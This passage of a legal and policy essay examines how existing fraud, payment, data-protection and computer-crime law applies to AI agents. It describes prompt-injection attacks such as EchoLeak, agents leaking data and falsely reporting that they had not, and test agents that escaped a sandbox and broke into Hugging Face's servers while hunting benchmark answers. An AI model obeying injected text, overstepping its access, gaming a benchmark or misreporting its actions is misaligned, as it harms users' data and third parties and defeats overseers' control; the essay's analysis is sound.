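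That comparison doesn't rule out that AI has increased fraud, because losses depend on defences as well as attacks. British firms stopped another £1.68 billion of attempted fraud in 2025, and better defences could hide a large rise in attempts.

### Old laws against new lies

A prosecutor rarely needs to know whether AI wrote a fraudulent message. Under the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, a person commits fraud if he dishonestly makes a false representation, knows that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intends to make a gain or cause a loss. A man who uses a cloned voice to ask a grandmother for bail money meets every requirement. The offence doesn't require the victim to believe him or pay him, so someone who sends ten thousand false letters can be guilty even if every recipient throws theirs away.

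American consumer protection law is just as indifferent to the tool. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that Congress enacted in 1938. In September 2024 it used that ban in a group of cases about AI. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Another was against Ascend Ecom, which had allegedly taken at least $25 million from customers by promising that its AI tools would help them earn thousands of dollars a month from online shops. (The ban also covers misleading claims about AI safety.)

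A third case, against Rytr, was harder. Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews in almost unlimited numbers. The FTC treated supplying this feature as unlawful in itself, because customers could use it to post fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside. Existing law plainly covered any fake reviews that customers might post, but the commissioners disagreed about whether the toolmaker should be held responsible for them.

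A new rule can help even when the offense is old. In April 2024 an FTC rule took effect against impersonating businesses and government agencies, whether the impersonator uses a cloned voice or their own. Such impersonation already counted as deception, but in 2021 the Supreme Court had cut back the FTC's power to recover money for victims. When someone breaks a specific rule, the FTC can ask a court for refunds and civil penalties.

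### When nobody can catch the fraudster

These laws are of limited use against people the police can't find or arrest. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting scams are ever caught. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of the losses in 2025 to cryptocurrency investment fraud, most of it committed by organised groups in Southeast Asia. American police need foreign governments' help there, and local authorities often protect the managers of the compounds. AI could make enforcement even harder, because a syndicate that uses software to run its conversations has no building full of workers for the police to raid.

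One response to fraud is to find and warn victims while they are being scammed. The FBI's Operation Level Up does this for cryptocurrency scams, and the bureau credits it with preventing more than $500 million in losses since 2024.

If the fraudster won't pay, American law mostly leaves the loss with victims who sent the money themselves. Britain moved much of the loss to the banks in October 2024. As Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025) explains, banks must now reimburse victims of authorised push payment scams unless the victims were grossly negligent. The duty covers transfers between UK accounts, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, and they may hold back up to £100 of a claim.

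If a pensioner sends £900 to a caller who sounds like her grandson, she gets back at least £800 without having to find the caller or prove that he used AI. The bank that held the fraudster's account used to have little financial reason to ask who was opening accounts and why. It has one now because it pays half of the refund.

In the first 18 months, firms returned 88% of the money lost in claims covered by the rule (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). They rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been too careless, and the regulator saw no sign that people had become significantly less cautious. In an independent review, the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated that the rule had cut losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000 (Payment Systems Regulator, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*).

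The 19% rise in losses reported by UK Finance doesn't necessarily contradict this estimate, because losses might have risen further without the rule, and the two sets of figures cover different payments. But UK Finance (2026) reasonably objects that the review's data, which are organised by date of payment, can miss recent cases, because victims of investment and romance fraud may discover the deception long after they pay. Patient, well-written conversation is also most useful to fraudsters in these scams.

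The banks' larger complaint is that they alone reimburse victims, although most scams begin online or by phone. City AM reports that two-thirds of authorised push payment cases start online but account for just over 30% of the losses. Charging platforms by the number of cases would therefore cost them about twice as much as charging them by losses. It might be better to make each company pay for the losses it could have prevented, since a platform can remove a fake advertisement and a bank can delay a suspicious payment. EU negotiators took roughly this approach in a provisional deal in November 2025. Under the deal, a platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate banks that had refunded the victims.

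Even a generous rule for banks would miss a large share of losses. About 74% of the losses that the FBI labels AI-related involved cryptocurrency, and cryptocurrency payments often fall outside the domestic transfers that the British rule covers.

### Can anyone deceive a machine?

So far the fraudster has always lied to a person. Suppose instead that Nadia asks an AI agent to buy her running shoes for under £100. A fraudster has set up a fake shop with invented reviews. The agent reads the reviews and pays £79, but the shoes never arrive. Nadia never saw the shop, so it isn't obvious that the fraudster deceived anyone.

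English law used to have trouble with such cases. In 1903 a judge defined deceiving as inducing a man "to believe that a thing is true which is false", and several later offences required a deception. Lawyers concluded that nobody could deceive a machine, because a machine has no mind. Someone who used a fake coin to get chocolate from a vending machine could still be guilty of theft. But a service is not property, so someone who dishonestly obtained one from an automatic system had not stolen anything, and might not be guilty of a deception offence either. The High Court still accepted the doctrine in 2004, in *Re Holmes*, an extradition case about money transferred through a bank's computer.

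The Fraud Act removed most of the problem by defining fraud by what the fraudster says and intends, whether or not anyone believes him. Under one subsection, a representation can count if somebody submits it to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". The government's example was a chip-and-PIN terminal. Nearly twenty years later, the same words probably cover an AI shopping agent, and Parliament never had to decide whether machines have beliefs. Germany had taken another route in 1986 by creating a separate offence of computer fraud.

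The subsection may not cover every trick. The fake shop's page could contain a hidden instruction for any visiting agent to send £79 to a certain account. An instruction is neither true nor false, so it may not be a representation. A prosecutor could argue that the page as a whole falsely implies a genuine sale, or could use computer-crime law instead.

### Did Nadia authorise the payment?

Convicting the fraudster would not by itself return Nadia's £79. British payment law entitles her to a refund if she did not consent to the payment, but her bank can argue that she consented by giving the agent her details and telling it to buy shoes. The reimbursement rule protects people who were tricked into consenting. But the Payment Systems Regulator describes such a scam as one in which "a consumer is deceived into sending a payment", and the fraudster deceived only Nadia's agent. Read literally,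 neither protection covers her.

This looks like a legal gap, since the rule's purpose plainly extends to her. The regulator could close it by treating a lie to the agent as a lie to its owner, perhaps with a single sentence like the one in the Fraud Act. If the agent had paid by card, Nadia could ask her bank for a chargeback, which reverses a payment for goods that never came, without having to show who was deceived.

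American law is less favourable to Nadia. Its rules on electronic transfers protect consumers when someone else initiates a payment without actual authority, but not when the consumer gave that person the means of access. A court could regard the agent as her own tool or as something like an assistant holding her card, and either way the payment looks authorised.

An AI agent can also misspend money without a fraudster's involvement. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) discusses a shopping agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, and compares such cases with agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent has implied authority to do what he reasonably understands his task to require. If his employer allows him $100 to send a parcel and he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself. This remedy fails for a program because software has no money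 of its own and lawsuits do not deter it.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) use agency law to identify problems and look to software and commercial practice for many of the solutions. In one of their examples, a historian called Marla asks an agent to find a rare book but forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' automatic pricing programs have pushed the price to $24 million. The agent tries to buy the book, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit. For smaller mistakes, Marla can set an alert for purchases above $250 or ask for a chargeback. Shops and banks can also refuse requests from agents that cause too many errors. Desai and Riedl argue that wild purchases are in no one's interest, so all these companies have a reason to keep the safeguards working.

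This is convincing for mistakes but less so for fraud, because a fake shop profits from the bad purchase. Nadia's £79 purchase would fall below both Marla's credit limit and her alert threshold. Fraudsters can set their prices to stay below such limits, and a page that fools one copy of a popular agent may fool thousands. But a developer can make every copy check a seller's history before it pays, which a person in a hurry seldom does, so agents might in time become harder to cheat than their owners.

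The company that supplies the agent may also have interests that conflict with the buyer's. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and chooses the $450 offer because its supplier has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty to the buyer. Riedl and Desai propose that developers train agents to respect that duty and to disclose whom they are acting for. Consumer protection law might already apply to a supplier that advertised its agent as working for the buyer, but the buyer would first have to learn that the cheaper offer existed.

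Suppliers may also try to blame the software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

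## Data leakage by AI agents: a known harm with a new route

Data leakage means that personal or confidential data reaches someone who should not have it. The harm is far older than AI, since clerks have long sent letters to the wrong people, but agents have added a new way for it to happen. An agent that buys shoes needs a card number, while one that arranges travel may also need a passport, a calendar and years of email, so its mistakes can expose much more.

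### Three ways to lose a passport scan

Suppose Nadia asks a travel company's AI agent to book a flight to her cousin's wedding in Lisbon. She connects the agent to her email so that it can find the date. A week later, a stranger has a scan of her passport that was attached to an old message in her inbox.

A thief may have stolen Nadia's password and logged in as her without permission, in which case she can shut the thief out by changing the password. Or an employee of the travel company may have accidentally emailed the scan to a mistyped address. The company can respond to that with better training or with software that flags unfamiliar addresses.

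The remaining possibility is that the stranger sent Nadia an email containing an instruction for her agent to forward the scan, and that the agent read the email while looking for the wedding date and forwarded the scan. This is prompt injection, in which someone puts text where an AI system will read it and the system treats the text as an instruction. The hidden instruction on a fake shop's page is another example.

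This attacker needed only Nadia's email address, not her password as the thief did, because the agent already had permission to open her inbox and send messages. The nearest human equivalent is a clerk who obeys an email that falsely claims to come from her boss, but most clerks would know that a line in a customer's letter is not an order from their employer, however it is phrased.

Language models are worse at telling the difference because the company's instructions, Nadia's request and the contents of her inbox all reach them as one long sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the company's words priority, but a cleverly worded message can sometimes overcome this training.

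Older software had a similar problem: text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. Separating them is harder with an agent, because the contents of an email are supposed to affect what it does. If Nadia's cousin writes that the wedding has moved to Saturday, the agent should book a different flight. A filter would have to let the cousin's sentence through and stop the stranger's, although both are email text that changes the agent's plans.

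### EchoLeak

In 2025 the security firm Aim Security found a flaw, now called EchoLeak, that made this possible in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that an attacker only had to send an employee an email. When Copilot later drew on that email, the text could make it gather other data the employee had access to and put that data in an image link. The employee's email or chat program then fetched the image automatically, which sent the data out without the employee clicking on anything.

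The attack got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter. It also relied on more ordinary weaknesses, since Copilot failed to remove certain links and an approved Microsoft web address could pass the data on. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use against customers.

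EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the route exists in commercial software, but not that anyone has lost data through it. Copilot was barely acting as an agent, since it was only answering questions. An agent that can send email by itself would give an attacker an easier way to extract data than an image link.

### How often agents leak

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that measured how often such attacks work. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt generally succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the harmful actions were not leaks, such as marking an email about an urgent contract deadline as read.

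Those models date from 2025, and the organisers have repeated the competition with newer ones, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because the attackers could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually lack this information, but could send the same message to many people at almost no cost. An email that fools one assistant in 200 would still fool 1,000 if it reached 200,000 people who use one.

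Agents also leak data when nobody is attacking them, which is closer to the employee's mistake. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks with invented data. One task was to email a manager an update on some job applicants. The files contained a note about one applicant's old criminal record, which the manager did not need to see, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put it in the email. The agents sent at least one protected item to the wrong person in anywhere from 32.5% of tasks, for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, to 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in a Google framework.

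These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a "complete and precise" email, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked information. The differences between the rates are more informative. On average, agents leaked 76.5% of the booking details they should have protected but only 17.1% of the credit-card information. A card number looks secret in almost any setting, while whether a hotel booking is private depends on who is asking.

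When each task was run five times, Claude Opus 5 leaked data at least once on 46% of tasks. If every task had been equally likely to cause a leak, a 32.5% chance per run would have produced at least one leak on about 86% of tasks (1 − 0.675⁵ ≈ 0.86). The leaks were therefore concentrated in the same tasks, so a company that tests its agent on realistic work before release should be able to find many of these leaks.

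The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea both tested three unnamed models on 12 tasks closer to ordinary work, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The share of runs without any data-handling fault ranged from 36.5% to 100%, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. In one run, a customer-service agent noted that it must not reveal an internal risk flag to a customer, revealed it, and then reported that it hadn't. In another, an agent booking a flight described a payment confirmation that had never appeared and entered the unconfirmed flights in a calendar.

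A buyer can't assume that a more capable agent will leak less data. *CI-Work* (2026) found that workplace agents that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested agents on everyday requests to a personal assistant. Among the agents that completed most of their tasks, the share of attempted runs with a leak ranged from 14.0% to 98.3%.

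### A lawful purpose

The General Data Protection Regulation and Britain's very similar version require the travel company to have a specific purpose and a lawful ground for using personal data. This duty applies unchanged when an agent handles Nadia's own data, because she asked for a flight and the company can't book one without her name and passport number.

But her inbox also contains messages from people who never asked the company for anything. Her aunt, for example, has written that she may miss the wedding because of chemotherapy. Nadia can't consent for her aunt. The regulation exempts Nadia, because she is arranging a family trip, but not the company whose agent reads the message.

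The European Data Protection Board, a body of EU data protection regulators, dealt with a similar problem in guidelines from 2020. Some payment apps read their customers' bank statements, which also name the people who have paid those customers. The Board accepted that an app could have a legitimate interest in handling these people's data as far as its service required, but not that it could then use the data for other purposes. By the same reasoning, the agent could read the aunt's message to find the date of the wedding, but the company could not add her to its mailing list. So for ordinary data about other people, the duty fits after guidance.

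It arguably fails for the chemotherapy, because health data needs an additional justification, most obviously the aunt's explicit consent, which the company doesn't have. In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warned in *Data protection and privacy risks* that agents may use such sensitive data in unexpected ways and that explicit consent may be difficult to obtain. A strict reading of the rule would also cause problems for a spam filter that scans the aunt's email, so the difficulty didn't begin with agents. But an agent might also mention her illness to a hotel, which a spam filter won't do.

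Another weakness of purpose limits is that a company could describe its purpose so broadly that it covers anything the agent might do, a risk the ICO also raises. "Booking the trip Nadia asked for" rules out most uses of her inbox, but almost any use could count as "assisting Nadia". Purpose limits therefore work for a travel-booking agent but are much harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant.

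### No more data than needed

The company may use only the personal data that its purpose requires, a duty known as data minimisation. The ICO says an organisation therefore should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Many of the people it consulted wanted users to choose beforehand what an agent could open, while others argued that an agent works better if it has access to more information from the start.

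Nadia's agent could search for her cousin's name instead of loading the whole inbox. But it can't always tell whether a message is relevant without reading it, and a human assistant would have the same difficulty.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) tested whether agents take only the data they need. For each of 1,182 cases, the researchers defined a minimum set of data that was enough to complete the task. In one case, an agent that needed a single vital sign from a patient's record also took the patient's national ID number and home address. The ten agents took unneeded personal data in 6.77% to 51.95% of cases. A small Llama model had the lowest rate but completed barely half of its tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate and completed the most tasks. These models are now old, so the rates may not describe current ones.

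Zhang and colleagues also told the agents to respect privacy, but this prevented only a small part of the excess. A company therefore probably can't meet this duty through instructions alone and has to restrict what the agent's tools return. The travel company could, for example, build an email search that returns only messages about the trip. The duty fits once companies have guidance, mainly on how narrow such a tool has to be.

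### Security and breach notification

The company must protect personal data with "appropriate" measures. This duty already covers leaks by AI agents, since it applies however the data gets out. In a 2023 case about a hack of the Bulgarian tax authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the organisation holding the data must prove its measures were appropriate, though a successful hack does not by itself prove that they were inadequate.

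The travel company would struggle to prove this if its agent read strangers' emails and could also send attachments anywhere without asking. No filter reliably stops every injection, so appropriate security must also limit the damage. For instance, the agent could ask Nadia before sending a document to a new address. The ICO compares such limits on access to the principle of least privilege, an established security practice of giving each user or program only the access it needs.

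If data leaks, the company must report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. These rules cover accidental disclosure as well as attacks, so they too apply to an agent's oversharing without any change.

A breach is much harder to notice when an agent causes it. A clerk who has emailed the wrong customer may realise it and tell someone, but the successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition usually left no sign in the agent's final answer, and the customer-service agent in Singapore and South Korea's tests gave a false report. A company that relies on such reports might never learn of a leak, so the 72 hours would never begin. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, concludes that checking the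 final output is not enough because data can leak at any step of an agent's work.

In its guidelines on data breaches, the European Data Protection Board already expects companies to have internal processes for detecting breaches. For an agent, that would presumably mean logging each file it opened and each message it sent. The ICO has asked companies for evidence on such logs, including how to make tampering detectable, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*.

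### Who is the controller?

Most of these duties fall on the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. A processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, has fewer. An agent cannot be a controller or a processor because it is not a person in law. The ICO says organisations remain responsible even if they try to blame the agent, as Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot.

In Nadia's case the roles are fairly clear. The travel company is the controller, because it decided to use an agent to book trips. The AI company that supplies the model is a processor as long as it only follows the travel company's instructions. If it keeps Nadia's emails to train its next model, it has chosen a purpose of its own and becomes a controller for that use. Under guidelines the European Data Protection Board adopted in 2021, regulators should look at who actually makes these decisions, even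 if the contract labels the parties differently.

Suppose instead that Nadia gets a general-purpose assistant directly from an AI company and connects it to tools from five other firms. She decides what to ask for, but the regulation exempts her. The AI company decided what the assistant can open and how long to keep the data, which suggests it is a controller, perhaps jointly with some of the toolmakers. Joint controllers have to agree on who does what. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* acknowledged that companies may find it harder to allocate responsibility in AI supply chains than in simpler ones, and the ICO now lists this problem among the novel risks of agents. The duty can work for agents once there is guidance on how to apply it, and companies need that guidance more here than for security.

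### "Not an excuse for poor compliance"

On 8 October 2026 the ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), the ICO had been asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments in which agents reportedly bypassed protections.

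The same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on how companies apply data protection law to agents. The call closed on 20 November, and the answers will inform the ICO's guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The call is not binding, but the ICO takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law, as Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

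Rijo counts 30 requests for evidence in the call. Eight concern transparency, and only three concern fairness and purpose limits together, although purpose limits may be the harder problem. The ICO also concedes that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges" and that companies will need technical and organisational solutions as well. It has continued to work from existing duties, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, sets out how they apply to AI in online advertising, a field that includes agents acting for consumers.

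Along with Nevinson's statement, the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. But it said that current training methods make it hard for developers to comply with the law, and that it was raising the problem with the government.

That admission is about training models, not about agents. To train a model, a developer gathers text about huge numbers of people it has never dealt with, and it can't easily remove one person's data from the finished model. Those difficulties don't explain why the travel company failed to protect Nadia's passport scan, which leaked from her inbox. Training and agents overlap if a developer trains a model on what its agents have read. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so data protection duties may apply to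 the model itself.

### Poor security or a problem with consent?

On the day of the ICO's announcement, the governance adviser Mark Neely argued that existing law already covers most of the harms agents are causing. By evening he had read the announcement and qualified his view. In *AI agents* (Neely, 2026), he still holds that the law applies but leaves open whether it works well enough in practice. He also points out that the ICO had made enquiries and obtained commitments but had not found anyone in breach.

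There is a good case that leakage by agents is ordinary poor security. EchoLeak depended partly on familiar flaws, and Microsoft fixed it. Giving a program more access than it needs is an old mistake. The software around the model, which engineers can change, also affects how often agents leak data. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and on 43.6% in another framework, OpenClaw.

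But prompt injection remained possible after EchoLeak was fixed, and better access controls would not have helped the job applicant with the criminal record, because the recruiter's agent was allowed to read the file and to write to the manager. The agent went wrong by passing information that the recruiters held for one purpose to the manager, who needed it for another.

Consent has a similar weakness. When Nadia connects her inbox to a general-purpose assistant, neither she nor its maker can list what it will read or do over the next year, so it is doubtful that she can give the specific, informed consent that the law requires. The ICO warns that personal assistants could "undermine data protection controls" because they combine information from many separate services. Nobody would have read ten years of email to book one flight, so the effort involved used to provide some protection, much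 as it did for court records scattered across many counties.

Which view is right depends mostly on how broad the agent's purpose is. A travel-booking agent that has a narrow email search and asks before it sends documents raises mainly security problems, which the existing duties cover. The objection about consent and purpose is much stronger for a general-purpose assistant. The wording of the law covers that assistant too, but an assistant with access to everything may be unable to comply. Regulators could enforce the duties and make companies sell narrower assistants. Alternatively, legislators could relax the duties, and people like Nadia's aunt would lose some protection so that others could have more useful assistants.

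## Cyberattacks that people order and attacks that nobody ordered

Somebody set out to get Nadia's passport scan. Computer-crime law normally starts with a person who acts on purpose like this, and it applies whatever tool they use. How it applies is much less certain when an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody asked it to enter.

### Attacks that people direct

Suppose a man tells an AI agent to get into a payroll company's computers and copy the employees' bank details. He may not know which flaw the agent will exploit, or understand it when the agent reports back, but the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't require him to. He meant to enter the computers without permission and take information, so he is as guilty as if he had typed every command himself.

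The US government has therefore treated such attacks mainly as an enforcement problem. Cohen and colleagues describe an executive order of 2 June 2026 that directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order relies on the existing statute.

One such campaign became public in November 2025, when Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations, including technology firms and government agencies (Fox Business, *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*). Anthropic believed this was the first large-scale cyberattack in which AI did most of the work. The hackers clearly intended the attack, but a state is unlikely to hand over hackers it sponsors, so the practical obstacle is the same as with the scam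 compounds in Southeast Asia.

It is harder to say how much AI has amplified hacking in general. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

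Although the share held steady, it implies that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. Neither figure measures attacks, because a single flaw can let criminals into one company or ten thousand. Many recorded flaws also come from defenders who found them first and want them fixed, so a rise in the records can be partly good news.

Some orders are also ambiguous. The Australian who wanted a place in a full fitness class apparently didn't ask for a break-in to get it. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* considers the case of an agent that misunderstands a "hapless user", and doubts that either the user or the developer would be at fault.

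### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but only as an exercise. In July 2026 it was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to find and exploit software flaws. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It also tried to isolate the test environment from the internet.

The agents got out of that environment on 8 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They were looking for answers to the benchmark's tasks. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. On 9 July they broke into an application on another company's cloud service. On 11 July they entered Hugging Face's servers, where they expected to find the solutions,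 and by the next day they had spread across several groups of its machines.

Many of the agents already had the correct answers by then. They kept looking for more because they had read about the benchmark online and concluded that it also checked how they had reached an answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

Schneier on Security quotes Hugging Face's later finding that the agents had opened five datasets apparently connected to the benchmark and read some technical records of search queries, but had accessed no other customer content. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists.

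Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ, partly because they start counting at different points. Hugging Face first described activity "over a weekend". Its later write-up, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, gives roughly two and a half days inside its systems. Cohen and colleagues put it at under two days. Hugging Face's detailed timeline covers about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, but includes the agents' earlier time on other companies' computers. The company recovered about 17,600 actions from that longer period, an average of one every 22 seconds.

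Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police. When it told the public on 16 July, it still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that its staff connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company. But California claims in its lawsuit that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). In both versions, Hugging Face noticed the attack days before OpenAI, whose agents were carrying it out.

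### Earlier and later incidents

The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the intrusion, it had described a separate incident, in which a model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to company figures quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed were involved in these incidents, or about one in 23,500, and the earliest incident dated from April.

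Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. The cause also differed from that in OpenAI's case. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no internet access. The models may therefore have mistaken real companies' computers for part of the exercise.

More reports about OpenAI's agents came out in the autumn. In a letter to the company, Senator Blumenthal (2026) writes that researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently by OpenAI agents exchanging messages. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the site by June. Blumenthal also cites an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while". According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents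 more than 80 times in testing. The complaint alleges that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

When OpenAI announced the July incident, Hugging Face's chief executive called it "possibly the first of its kind". Given these disclosures, it now looks more like the first that the public heard about, although OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe.

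### What was new about it

The harm was familiar. Companies have been repairing machines and replacing passwords after break-ins for decades.

How the intrusion came about is more contested. Hugging Face called it unlike any it had handled. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis for security professionals, called the techniques "mundane" and said that any of its readers would recognise the sequence. SANS also considered it new that an AI system drove the attack from beginning to end, so the two accounts partly agree.

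SANS describes both speed and autonomy as new, but they are different kinds of change. Speed is an amplification, since a large enough team of people could have taken an action every 22 seconds. Autonomy is a new route to the harm because it removes the person who decides to attack, and deterrence has always depended on that person. The threat of prison may stop someone who is considering stealing from a company's servers, but nobody at OpenAI was considering doing so.

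SANS also advised readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until somebody independent had confirmed it, because a company may gain from seeming to have a dangerously powerful product. That was reasonable in July. Since then, Hugging Face has reconstructed the attack from its own records, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, have investigated the models' behaviour. But Blumenthal cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI gave the two groups data on only one week, so the outside evidence is better for the intrusion than for what the agents had been doing in the months before it.

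Another of SANS's reassurances is out of date. It cited benchmark results in which the strongest models solved only about 10% to 20% of exploitation tasks. OpenAI's August account implies that its models had together produced a correct answer at least once for 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 78%. Succeeding once in many attempts is easier than achieving the same normal success rate, but the gap is still large.

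Hugging Face also used language models in its defence, to spot the intrusion and analyse the attackers' log, and says it did in hours what would usually take days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from a criminal doing the same, so the company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines. This complicates Kapoor and colleagues' question about ease of defence, because safeguards had been reduced on the attacking models but not on the models the defenders tried first.

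### The worm of 1988

Bruce Schneier's comparison with the Morris worm helps show how much of this was unprecedented. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted it to spread quietly and expose weak security, but it multiplied much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. A common but rough estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. An appeals court upheld his conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1991. The prosecution had to prove that he intended unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

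The Morris worm is a good precedent for an experiment that does far more harm than its author meant, and for software that enters thousands of computers without anyone directing each step. But Morris chose to release his program, while OpenAI's agents picked a target nobody had given them and escaped an environment OpenAI had tried to close off.

Suppose Morris had been testing his worm on a few isolated computers in his office, and somebody had left a network cable plugged in. Prosecutors in 1988 would have faced a case with a harmful program, a careless experimenter and no intended access to anyone else's computer. That is close to what happened at Anthropic. The legal question of accidental release could therefore have come up without AI. It rarely did, because programs that break into computers usually got out only when somebody released them on purpose. An agent that can find its own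 way out makes accidental release much more likely.

### Whose intention counts?

Every element of the American offence except intention is easy to match to the July facts. According to Above the Law, Hugging Face's servers were protected computers, the agents had no authorisation, and they obtained information. The statute doesn't require anybody to have made a profit or borne a grudge.

The agents' written reasoning provides some evidence of purpose. One agent noted that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then considered the goal and carried on. If a human hacker had written that note, it would be nearly a confession. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that the law should sometimes treat an AI system's actions as intentional, depending on a set of factors and on the legal rule at issue. The paper argues that this doesn't require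 making AI systems legal persons, because a system's legal status is a separate question from who is responsible for its conduct.

Their separation is useful, but it leaves much undecided. Even if a court accepted that the agents meant to enter Hugging Face's servers, it would still have to connect that purpose to a defendant. A company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to a ruling quoted in Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the looming problem of criminal scienter*. An agent's purpose can't substitute for an employee's intent unless courts or legislators decide that it should.

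Cohen and colleagues try to solve this problem with the statute's more serious offences, one of which punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They suggest that a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. The prosecutor would still have to prove intentional access. Above the Law also doubts that the test was criminally reckless, because developers normally remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, and OpenAI never told the models to attack Hugging Face and took steps to contain them.

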